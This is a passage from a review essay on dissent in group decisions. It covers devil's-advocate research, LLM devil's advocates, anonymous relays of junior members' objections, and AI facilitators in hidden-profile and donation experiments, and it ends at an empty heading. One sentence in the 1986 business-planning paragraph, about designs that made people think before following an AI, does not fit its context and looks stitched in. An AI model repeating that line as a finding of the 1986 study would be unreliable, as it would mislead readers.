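Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared genuine dissent with assigned dissent. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed the same scripted objections in every condition. In one condition, she appeared to object of her own accord. In the other three, participants knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants in one of these three were told nothing about her real opinion, those in another that she disagreed with the position she was defending, and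 those in the third that she agreed with it. Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced genuine dissent produced more and better solutions than those in any of the devil's advocate conditions. Results did not differ among those three conditions, so knowing that the advocate believed what she was saying did not help.

Nemeth's explanation is that a devil's advocate shows none of the courage of a real dissenter, and that others engage less because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. She makes a similar point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. This is plausible, but the experiments measured the effect of the role, not the reason for it. They also measured individuals' thoughts and ideas, and neither task had a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues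 point out that creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that encountering a dissenting opinion alone may differ from arguing about it in a group. Nemeth's claim that devil's advocates do not stimulate good decision-making therefore goes further than her data.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared genuine and assigned dissent in live discussion. They placed 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies in groups of three, in which either all members agreed or two disagreed with one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers again measured a step before the decision, in this case whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Genuine disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this. The groups' confidence was an important part of the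 explanation, which suggests that people look for contrary evidence when a colleague's disagreement has made them less sure.

Assigned dissent may work best as an addition to genuine dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to put more money into a failing course of action. This tendency fell over a series of investment decisions in groups that had both genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for members with real doubts to speak. Nemeth says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. The result poses a problem for chairs, because the panels that most need a devil's advocate are those whose members all agree.

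### The case for assigned dissent

Research on business planning is more favorable to assigned dissent. Much of it concerns two techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, which Mason introduced in 1969, someone also presents a counter-plan, and the group debates both plans. Fjermestad, in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies in the fifty years that followed.

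In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both techniques with an ordinary search for consensus. Groups that used either technique produced better recommendations and identified better underlying assumptions than consensus groups did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again. The designs that made people think before following an AI were also more effective but less popular.

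Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, examined how much groups added to what their members could do alone. Groups using either technique made significantly better recommendations than their average member did. Consensus groups did not, so they gained little from the time they spent meeting.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both techniques better than relying on an expert's advice without structured conflict. It is unclear which of the two works better. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized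 Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite in 25 groups, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to write their plans.

These findings are compatible with Nemeth's. She compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters, while the planning studies compared devil's advocates with no dissent at all. An assigned critic could easily be better than no dissent and still be less effective than a genuine dissenter.

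It is less certain that the objections themselves produced the gains. Both techniques also require the group to set out a plan and hear it criticised before closing the discussion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this structure might explain the improvement. Testing this would require groups that follow the same steps with nobody assigned to object. If those groups did equally well, a good agenda would be a simpler remedy than a devil's advocate.

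### What dissent needs from the group

Dissent has no effect if nobody voices it, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues observe that members of organisations often keep diverging views to themselves. It also needs people who can act on it. De Dreu and West (2001) surveyed work teams and found that minority dissent was associated with more innovation only where members took a large part in decisions. More innovation does not necessarily mean better decisions, however, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are wary of studies that ask people to recall how much their team disagreed. People who believe that dissent helps may remember more of it in teams that succeeded.

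Meta-analyses of conflict in teams are even less encouraging. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams reporting more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, as did teams reporting more personal friction. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) analysed more studies and found almost no average relationship between performance and disagreement about work, though the relationship was more favourable where the disagreement did not turn personal. These findings are mostly correlations, and a team may quarrel because it is already failing. They are consistent with the pilot experiment, in which strangers met once and had no relationship to damage. Members of a panel that meets every month have to keep working together after an argument. Klocke cites field research in which dissent improved decisions only where colleagues trusted each other.

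The timing of dissent may also matter. Klocke describes an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2005) in which merely telling people what the other members preferred made them worse at solving a hidden profile. A chair who opens a meeting by asking everyone for a favourite could therefore do harm, even though the answers would reveal any disagreement. The alternative is to discuss the facts before anyone states a preference. Groups told to do this shared more information in all three studies that Klocke reviews. Only two of those studies measured decision quality, and it improved in just one.

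### A machine that objects without holding a view

A program that objects to whatever a panel proposes is much like a devil's advocate. Because it would object to any proposal, its objection is no evidence that this one is flawed, and nothing the members say will change its position. Going by Nemeth's results, the members will answer its points and think of more reasons for their original choice. Making the program sound sincere would probably not help, since human advocates were no more effective when people knew that they believed their assigned position. But those experiments involved only people, and an audience may respond differently to software.

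Suppose instead that the program assesses the candidates itself and objects only when its assessment differs from the panel's. The objection is then informative, because the program would not have objected if the assessments had matched. In that respect the objection resembles genuine dissent, whether or not the program believes anything. How seriously a panel takes it will depend partly on whether the members know that the program doesn't object every time.

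The pilot experiment suggests a use for machines in which sincerity may matter less. Groups found candidate C when they talked about C, and most needed a member who kept C in the discussion. A program could help by asking about a candidate the panel has neglected, or by raising a fact that only one member knows. Members who already have a favourite might still discount what they hear, as they do with facts from colleagues. Even so, a program without a view of its own should do more good by adding facts about overlooked candidates than by attacking the front-runner.

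## AI that argues against a group or speaks for its minority

A language model can bring dissent into a hiring panel's meeting in at least three ways. It can argue against the AI ranking, so that members examine the software's advice before following it. It can argue against whichever candidate most members prefer. Or it can take a private message from a member who disagrees and post the objection as its own, so that nobody learns which colleague wrote it.

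An AI can argue against the software's ranking, which should help a panel that trusts the software too much, or against the majority, which should help a panel that agrees too soon. It can also relay messages for a panel member who already disagrees but is afraid to speak. Researchers have tried all three, but they have mostly recorded how people felt about the discussion or how far they changed their minds. The evidence on whether people made better decisions comes mainly from one experiment with an old model.

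### Four devil's advocates and a crime prediction

Groups may need more protection from AI advice than individuals do. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites the team's earlier finding that groups relied on an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, even when the AI was wrong. The team then tested whether a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 could help.

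Participants met online in groups of three, though some groups lost a member. They judged whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a profile with eight attributes, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, and made a private prediction. The group then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp and discussed the case by text chat. Everyone then predicted again, and the majority's answer became the group's decision. This study did measure decision quality, by comparing predictions with what the defendants went on to do.

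To give RiskComp a blind spot, the researchers trained it without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier adult crimes, then included such defendants among the cases. RiskComp was right about 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Two of the four devil's advocates opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the group's initial majority. For each target, one version posted three short critiques at the start and then posted nothing more. The other, interactive version checked each message a participant wrote. If the message analysed the case and sided with the position under attack, the advocate replied with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning. The study had 350 participants in 120 groups, and each group judged eight defendants, either with one of the advocates or with none.

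Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, and its result barely passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.047). Because Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with the control groups, the chance that at least one would pass the threshold by luck was as high as 19%. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong answers is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case in eight. The gain was larger in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, where 26 of 46 groups decided correctly when a model managed their discussion and 15 of 46 did without it, although the tasks differed.

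None of the advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The interactive advocate's gain came mostly from familiar cases, so it gave little reliable help where RiskComp was weakest. GPT-3.5 had no information about how the researchers had trained RiskComp. In one group it still generated the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but participants could not answer it from the practice cases.

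Surprisingly, groups that read the non-interactive version's critiques of RiskComp seemed to follow RiskComp's *correct* advice slightly more often, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Perhaps a few weak objections made the advice look sound, much as Nemeth's participants thought of more reasons for their own position after hearing a devil's advocate, but the difference may equally be noise.

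The advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 argued too weakly to change a majority's mind, or that its challenges lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. Criticising the AI also avoids embarrassing anyone in the group. But only 17 groups had the interactive advocate that opposed the majority, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The direct comparison between opposing the majority and opposing RiskComp also fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Objecting to the AI's recommendation is therefore the more promising, but still unproven, way to encourage appropriate reliance.

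The groups with the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp were the most accurate in the study but rated their own performance lowest. They also wrote about 200 more words than the control groups and found their teammates' information less useful (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Problems with the advocate do not obviously explain these ratings, since participants rated the interactive advocates higher for quality than the non-interactive ones. Some participants complained that an advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that were not in the profile. But the interactive advocates also corrected misreadings, such as taking a 21-year-old for a juvenile, and sometimes asked particular members for their views, although nobody had programmed them to.

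A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, but that might not improve decisions. RiskComp was right for 56% of the defendants in the pool, so a program that always opposed it argued for the wrong answer more often than not. Groups can still gain from such a program if its criticism leads them to reject bad advice more often than good advice. That becomes less safe to assume as the program becomes more persuasive.

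### Relaying a junior member's objections

Even a good counterargument may not help a group member who disagrees but fears the consequences of saying so. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 Korean adults in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option and the junior's favoured a bold one, so the junior usually disagreed with them. The seniors would also decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus.

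Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with one of two programs running on GPT-4o. One program posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question about the option the group was leaning towards. The other did the same but also accepted private messages from the junior, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The program's own objections helped hide the junior's, and the seniors didn't know that it could relay messages.

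The juniors rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7. Psychological safety means feeling free to disagree without being punished, and marginalisation means feeling excluded.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalisation | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

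Counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, and left their sense of safety roughly unchanged. The relay, designed to protect juniors, made them feel less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. The seniors' ratings changed little. All 24 juniors rated a discussion without AI, but only 12 rated each program, and their ratings varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

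The interviews suggest why the relay failed. Seniors gave the program's messages little weight because a machine seemed to have written them; one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when they ignored a counterargument the machine had generated, but when they ignored a relayed message, she watched them dismiss her own argument. Juniors also had to wait for the program's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on, and one found the paraphrase too formal.

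Lee and colleagues report that the relay increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 709 characters with the relay and 578 without AI, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not send significantly more messages either.

Neither task had a correct answer, so the study measured participants' experience, including how good they thought the decision was, but could not measure decision quality itself. About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and neither program appears to have changed that. So the juniors who saw counterarguments were happier with a process that still usually went against them. That may benefit the juniors, but an employer could also use such a program to make staff content with being overruled. One junior thought the group might as well decide without the AI if the outcome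 was going to be the same.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, appears to support the result on counterarguments. In the study, 48 people in 12 groups used a program of the same kind. Both seniors and juniors became more satisfied with the process and the outcome, while psychological safety did not change significantly. Again, the study measured experience and not the quality of decisions. One senior said the program was a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on.

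The two papers probably shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the 2026 experiment seems to include the 12 groups from 2025. In both papers, juniors with AI counterarguments rated psychological safety at 4.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.15, and some of the interview quotations are nearly identical.

### Anonymity and authenticity

In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee and Lee use the same experiment to argue more broadly that designers confuse anonymity with authenticity. Authenticity here means that a group hears a member's view as that member's own and credits them for it. Someone who speaks through a machine avoids social risk but gives up ownership of the argument and responsibility for it. Lee and Lee also warn that powerful members may rebut the machine to strengthen their own position, and that the organisations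 that most need such a tool may be the least likely to adopt it.

The relay hid from the seniors both who disagreed and the fact that anyone did. In a large group, at least, hiding the speaker's identity is enough to protect them. Hiding the existence of the disagreement as well removes evidence. If a hiring panel reads, "A member of this panel thinks the front-runner's references are weak," the other members learn that the dissent is genuine. If the same objection comes from a program that objects after every eight messages, they can judge only the argument itself.

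The seniors' behaviour fits this account. Several participants also told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. But the experiment doesn't show that authenticity would have solved the problem. No group received an anonymous message labelled as a colleague's, so the study cannot separate the effect of hiding the author from the effect of presenting a person's message as a machine's. The delays, the paraphrasing and the extra work may also explain part of the juniors' dissatisfaction.

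Lee and colleagues had a good reason to disguise the dissent. In a group of three seniors who agree and one junior who doesn't, a message that one member disagrees nearly identifies the junior. The same is true of a three-person hiring panel, but not of a committee of 15. Small groups may therefore have to choose between protecting a dissenter and showing that the dissent is real, while larger groups can do both.

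According to the 2025 paper, the juniors risked only a bonus of 5,000 won, a few dollars. An employee who could lose her job might reasonably prefer being ignored to being identified, and without a relay she might say nothing. The case for authenticity is strongest where people can speak openly without much risk, which is also where they least need a relay. Lee and colleagues accept that relaying could still be useful in organisations that punish open dissent severely.

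Some of the relay's faults look fixable. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender edit the paraphrase and choose when it appears, and making the group reply briefly to each objection before it votes. Requiring a reply would make a relayed message harder to ignore without revealing who wrote it, but nobody in the experiment tried this, and seniors could still answer with a single dismissive line.

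### Speaking for people outside the room

A program can also voice the objections of people who are absent from a discussion but affected by its result. Han and Martelaro (2026) tried this in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* with 45 design students who were inexperienced at handling conflicts between stakeholders. Each student worked alone to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, 15 students simply reviewed their work, and 15 read written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. An AI agent gave the other 15 two rounds of objections, each on behalf of a particular group and in a deliberately adversarial tone.

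Some objections led to specific changes. One student had planned a chatbot that would settle every question online. The agent objected that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, so the student changed the chatbot to take down the details and pass the person on to the city's call centre.

Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.9 of their ideas, compared with 1.6 for those who read the written steps and 0.5 for those who only reviewed their work. Both groups that received help edited significantly more ideas than the group that did not, but the difference between the agent and the written steps was not significant. As in business planning, the structure of the exercise may explain much of the effect, although with 15 students in each condition, the study could have been too small to detect an advantage for the agent.

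Han and Martelaro counted changes to the designs and asked students to rate their own work, but no independent judge compared the results, and more changes do not necessarily make a design better. They describe their findings as exploratory. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent, though no real resident had seen them. Students could also mark ideas to stop the agent from objecting to them further, and 11 of the 15 did so. This gave them control over the criticism, but a hiring panel could use the same option to shield its favourite candidate from objections.

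In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI that looks for missing views with one that looks for agreement. Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed two Dutch climate policies: compulsory improvements to the energy performance of homes, and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes and paused five times for a message from the AI. Every group used the consensus-seeking AI for one policy and the diversity-seeking AI for the other.

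The consensus-seeking AI summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The diversity-seeking AI drew on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. The researchers had sorted the respondents into clusters and used a language model to write a profile of a typical person in each. The AI picked a profile whose views nobody in the discussion had expressed and raised counterarguments from that person's perspective, supported by published documents. Unlike the relay, this method can show a group that real people hold a view without exposing anyone present, if the profile describes those people accurately.

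With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already favoured, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the diversity-seeking AI, most groups became more moderate. Participants said that this AI balanced the arguments more than it relieved the pressure to conform. Xia and colleagues suggest that an invented person, even one based on survey data, has less social influence than someone in the room.

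Four groups are far too few to establish a difference, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than conclusive. Every discussion included one of the two AIs, so the study cannot show whether the consensus-seeking AI pushed groups further than they would have gone alone. It measured participants' experience and changes in their attitudes, but not decision quality, because the groups made no decision and the policies had no correct answer. Becoming more moderate does not necessarily make a group more accurate, since a group that starts out leaning the right way may have good reason to become more certain.

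## AI facilitators that draw out what group members know

A facilitator manages a group's discussion by tracking who has spoken, which options the members have compared and how much time is left, whereas a devil's advocate tells the group what might be wrong with its choice. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* distinguishes process interventions, which give a discussion structure, from content interventions, which add a judgement or a new fact. For example, asking to hear from the member who read the references is a process intervention, while calling the references weak is a content intervention.

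A facilitator therefore doesn't need to know the right answer, or even the facts. In the three-member hiring panel from the first section, a program with no information about the candidates could have asked each member for a point in candidate A's favour, and so drawn out the facts that only X knew. Human facilitators already do this work, but those listed in one American directory typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, which few hiring panels would pay.

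### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* tested whether an AI facilitator could draw out what group members know. The experiment put 1,475 people into 281 groups, in which five members had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers wrote ten facts about each city. If a good fact counts as 1, a bad one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. On those facts Myloria always scored 3 and its rivals 1 or 2, so all five members had reason to prefer Myloria even though Eldoron was the best choice.

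The groups discussed the cities by text chat for ten minutes. Some had no help, and some saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth human participant or GPT-4o (a 2024 model). Human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever a member addressed it.

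Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, without sending more messages. They also mentioned more than groups with a human facilitator, although the human facilitators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. Much of the gain probably came from quiet members. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, and its groups were the most likely to hear something new from every member.

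| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.42), so neither kind of facilitator had a detectable effect on the decision. This may be because the extra facts hardly changed which city came out ahead on a simple count (middle row), and many groups ignored that count anyway. At least 40% of the groups with an AI facilitator had mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron and still chose another city.

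Groups seem to have judged the cities mainly by what they heard about Myloria. The choice between the two cities was almost twice as strongly related to Myloria's score on the facts mentioned as to Eldoron's. This is only a correlation, and a group might have good reasons to weigh some facts more heavily than others. But it fits the earlier finding that people judge new facts in light of their existing preference. Getting members to share more facts does not remove that bias, even when the facilitator also keeps a tally.

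### Scoring whether to intervene

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports a better result. In that experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, while B and C had three each. Every member saw the ratings for the same four attributes, plus two that nobody else in the group saw. The researchers divided the ratings so that each member's information favoured a different candidate.

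A third of the groups had no help. Another third had a shared facilitator that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a facilitator that sent private messages. The facilitators ran on GPT-5. The shared one was told which attributes each member had information about, but no facilitator had the ratings or the right answer.

The facilitators did not post on a fixed schedule. The system checked the chat every ten seconds, and when it found a new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

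- A **summary** scored higher when members were discussing several attributes at once or repeating themselves.
- A **nudge** to a quiet member scored higher when one or two people dominated, or when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines.
- A **devil's advocate** message scored higher when everyone agreed quickly and nobody had objected.

Each score was lower if the facilitator had recently made the same kind of intervention. GPT-5's instructions described 80 to 100 as a strong need, 60 to 70 as moderate, 40 to 50 as neutral and 10 to 30 as counterproductive. The system intervened only if the highest of the three scores was above 70, the top of the moderate range.

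Suppose two members have settled on candidate B and the third has only said hello. GPT-5 might score a summary at 35, a nudge at 85 and a devil's advocate message at 65. Only the nudge's score is above the threshold, so GPT-5 writes a nudge of no more than 75 words. If the nudge had scored 70, the system would have posted nothing. Before posting the nudge, the system checks the chat again. If the third member has just spoken, it discards the nudge and rescores the conversation.

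The researchers based the threshold on the wording of the scoring guide and on pilot conversations. They did not compare different thresholds, so 60 or 80 might work better.

All three members chose candidate A in 15 of the 46 groups without help (32.6%). With each kind of facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%). Pooling the two kinds gives a rough 95% interval for the gain of 7 to 41 percentage points. The experiment did not test the summaries, nudges and devil's advocate messages separately, so it can't show which of them helped.

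Better information sharing is probably not the whole explanation. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the ratings of candidate A that only one member had seen. The shared facilitator raised this to 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, yet they chose A as often as groups with the shared facilitator.

### Better judgement or more agreement

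A group in this experiment succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so one that split two to one in A's favour counted as a failure. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate just by making groups more likely to agree. Facilitated groups did write about 60% more messages expressing agreement, and they were much more often unanimous. The paper gives the increase in unanimity as odds ratios, from which the number of groups follows:

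| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Facilitated groups agreed on a wrong candidate in 23 of 92 cases (25%), compared with 17% for groups without a facilitator. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that facilitation made unanimous mistakes rarer. Among the groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one. If facilitation had made agreement more common but the groups that agreed had still been right only 65% of the time, the success rate would have reached 53%, so more frequent agreement could account for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained.

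The facilitators did more than push groups to agree, since most of the extra agreement was on the correct candidate, A. If the 92 facilitated groups had behaved like the groups without help, 46 would have been unanimous, 30 of them for A. Instead, 75 were unanimous, 52 of them for A, so 22 of the 29 additional unanimous choices were correct. If those 29 groups had agreed on one of the three candidates at random, about ten would have chosen A.

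But some of those groups might have had a majority for A. If half of all the split groups had two votes for A, the success rate by majority vote would be 58% without a facilitator and 66% with one, a gain of about 8 points instead of 24.

The researchers also worked out how many members of each group could tell that A was best from their own information and what others had mentioned. In groups where at most one member could tell, 21% chose A without a facilitator and 45% with one. One member had information favouring A from the start, so some groups may have accepted that member's view without hearing the facts that justified it. Those groups might have agreed as readily with a member who argued for B or C.

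Participants earned a bonus only if their group was unanimous and right, so a split vote cost them as much as a wrong choice. A hiring panel might prefer a split vote to a wrong choice, because the chair could see from the split that the case is doubtful and that the panel should perhaps interview again.

### Why the two experiments may have differed

The two experiments differed in many ways besides their results:

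| | Choosing a host city | Choosing a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Members per group | 5 | 3 |
| Members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| How to judge the options | Weigh good and bad facts | Count exceptional ratings |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| AI intervened | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When a score was above 70 |
| Instructions to act as devil's advocate | No | Yes |
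| Discussion time | 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Pay | $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 for a unanimous right choice |
| A right decision required | A majority | Unanimity |
| Right without AI | 31% | 33% |
| Right with AI | 23% | 57% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results. In the host-city experiment, a rough 95% interval for the AI's effect runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, which excludes a gain of 24. So some difference in the designs probably mattered, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

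The members' starting positions are a plausible cause. In the experiment on choosing a pilot, groups did far better when one member already preferred the best candidate than when all members preferred the same wrong one. Getting everyone to speak should help more when somebody already has reason to argue for the right answer, and nobody in the host-city experiment had such a reason.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found a similar pattern when people reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it. In 303 groups whose members held opposing views, reflection improved the quality of discussion by 0.38 standard deviations compared with no reflection. In 88 groups without opposing views, it made no clear difference. The study didn't measure the quality of decisions, and it was less likely to detect an effect in groups without opposing views because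 there were fewer of them.

The rule for judging the options could matter just as much. Participants choosing a professor had to show they understood the rule, and then they only needed to count. The facilitator's summaries listed each candidate's exceptional ratings, so once members had shared enough of them, a summary almost solved the task. The host-city groups had to decide for themselves how much warm evenings or a confusing street layout should count, which left more room for their initial preference to influence them. Most hiring decisions also require people to decide how much each factor should count.

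The researchers who ran the professorship experiment suggest a harder test, in which all members start with the same wrong favourite. This case matters more for a hiring panel whose members have all read the same AI ranking, because they would probably share a favourite. The host-city groups also shared a favourite, and facilitation didn't help them.

### How a neutral facilitator can steer a group

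A facilitator with no instructions to favour any option can still influence what a group chooses. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Each group held three five-minute discussions on different sets of three charities, and members stated their preferred split before and after each one. Groups that agreed more had more weight in the final donation. Everyone had the same information and there was no right answer, so the study measured agreement and influence but not accuracy.

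In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised, and the other intervened when it detected a problem, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summarising one and 26 with the problem-detecting one. The differences were not significant, but at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

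The facilitators did affect where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less of the money with the problem-detecting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it covered nine charities, so the exact figures should be read with caution. But both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the donations were real.

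Parisi and colleagues think the main cause is that facilitators repeat what members propose, which can make an extreme suggestion look like a serious option. In one discussion from the smaller experiment, a member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but was happy to change. The facilitator repeated both proposals, and the first member offered to accept the second. The facilitator then asked the group to approve the 50–50 split, and members confirmed it when asked by name.

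The facilitator had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans something, and the group might have reached the same result without it. But one member's tentative suggestion had become the proposal that everyone else had to accept or oppose. An AI could have the same effect on a hiring panel by announcing, after two members have spoken, that the panel is leaning towards candidate B. It would probably be safer to summarise the facts about each candidate and leave out members' preferences until everyone has spoken, although none of these experiments tested that.

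This kind of steering is hard for group members to detect. No group could know how it would have divided the money without the facilitator, and the researchers saw the shift only when they compared hundreds of discussions.

### Feeling included and being included

Most participants in the larger charity experiment preferred having a facilitator. In nearly 200 comments explaining why, they mentioned inclusion, for example that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. Yet members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator, a gap that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". The variance in messages per member was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising one and 2.1 with the problem-detecting one, even though the problem-detecting one made 251 invitations to quiet members.

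But the evidence that people *felt* more included is mixed. When asked after each discussion whether they had felt heard, participants gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The comments about inclusion came from people explaining why they liked a facilitator, so they may not reflect how the others felt. The number of messages is also a crude measure of inclusion, because someone who writes little can still have a lot of influence if colleagues respond. Praise for a facilitator's inclusiveness therefore seems to be poor evidence that the group listened to its members more equally.

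Members can also feel less benefit than an AI facilitator's purpose or results would suggest. In the host-city experiment, the AI got more members to contribute facts, but members of its groups did not feel better able to contribute than members of other groups. The relay that Lee and Lee discuss was meant to help junior members participate, but it left them feeling less safe and less satisfied.

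Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. In the professorship experiment, participants rated the shared facilitator significantly higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, although both kinds of group were right equally often. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. Facilitated groups were right more often than groups without help, but they did not rate their discussions any higher.

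An AI facilitator can also be intrusive. Participants in the host-city experiment thought the AI was better than human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans. Some members welcomed being called on, but one felt singled out.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, developed a facilitator that intervenes less. They started with 432 conversations led by AI facilitators with hand-written instructions. A language model drew lessons from these conversations and turned them into rules, which it revised repeatedly. In 462 new conversations, a facilitator using these rules wrote 29% fewer words than the earlier ones. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and the groups did about as well at their tasks.

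The two sets of groups took part at different times, so differences between the participants might explain some of the improvement. The tasks were an open discussion, a negotiation and a choice of charity. None was a hidden profile, so it is unclear whether a facilitator that says less would still draw out a fact that only one member knows.

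## Showing one decision-maker several answers instead of one

Many decisions are made by one person rather than a group. A manager hiring alone has no colleague to disagree with her, so any second view has to come from the software. Designers have tried listing several options, giving the evidence for and against each, adding a second adviser, and letting the person argue with the AI.

The argument for these designs is that an AI's first choice may be wrong, and the right answer is more likely to be on the screen if the system also shows its second and third choices. A person who sees three answers also can't simply accept a single recommendation, so she has to think about the case. This works only if the list includes the right answer noticeably more often than the first choice is right, the person recognises it, and having to choose actually makes her think.

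### Recognising the right answer

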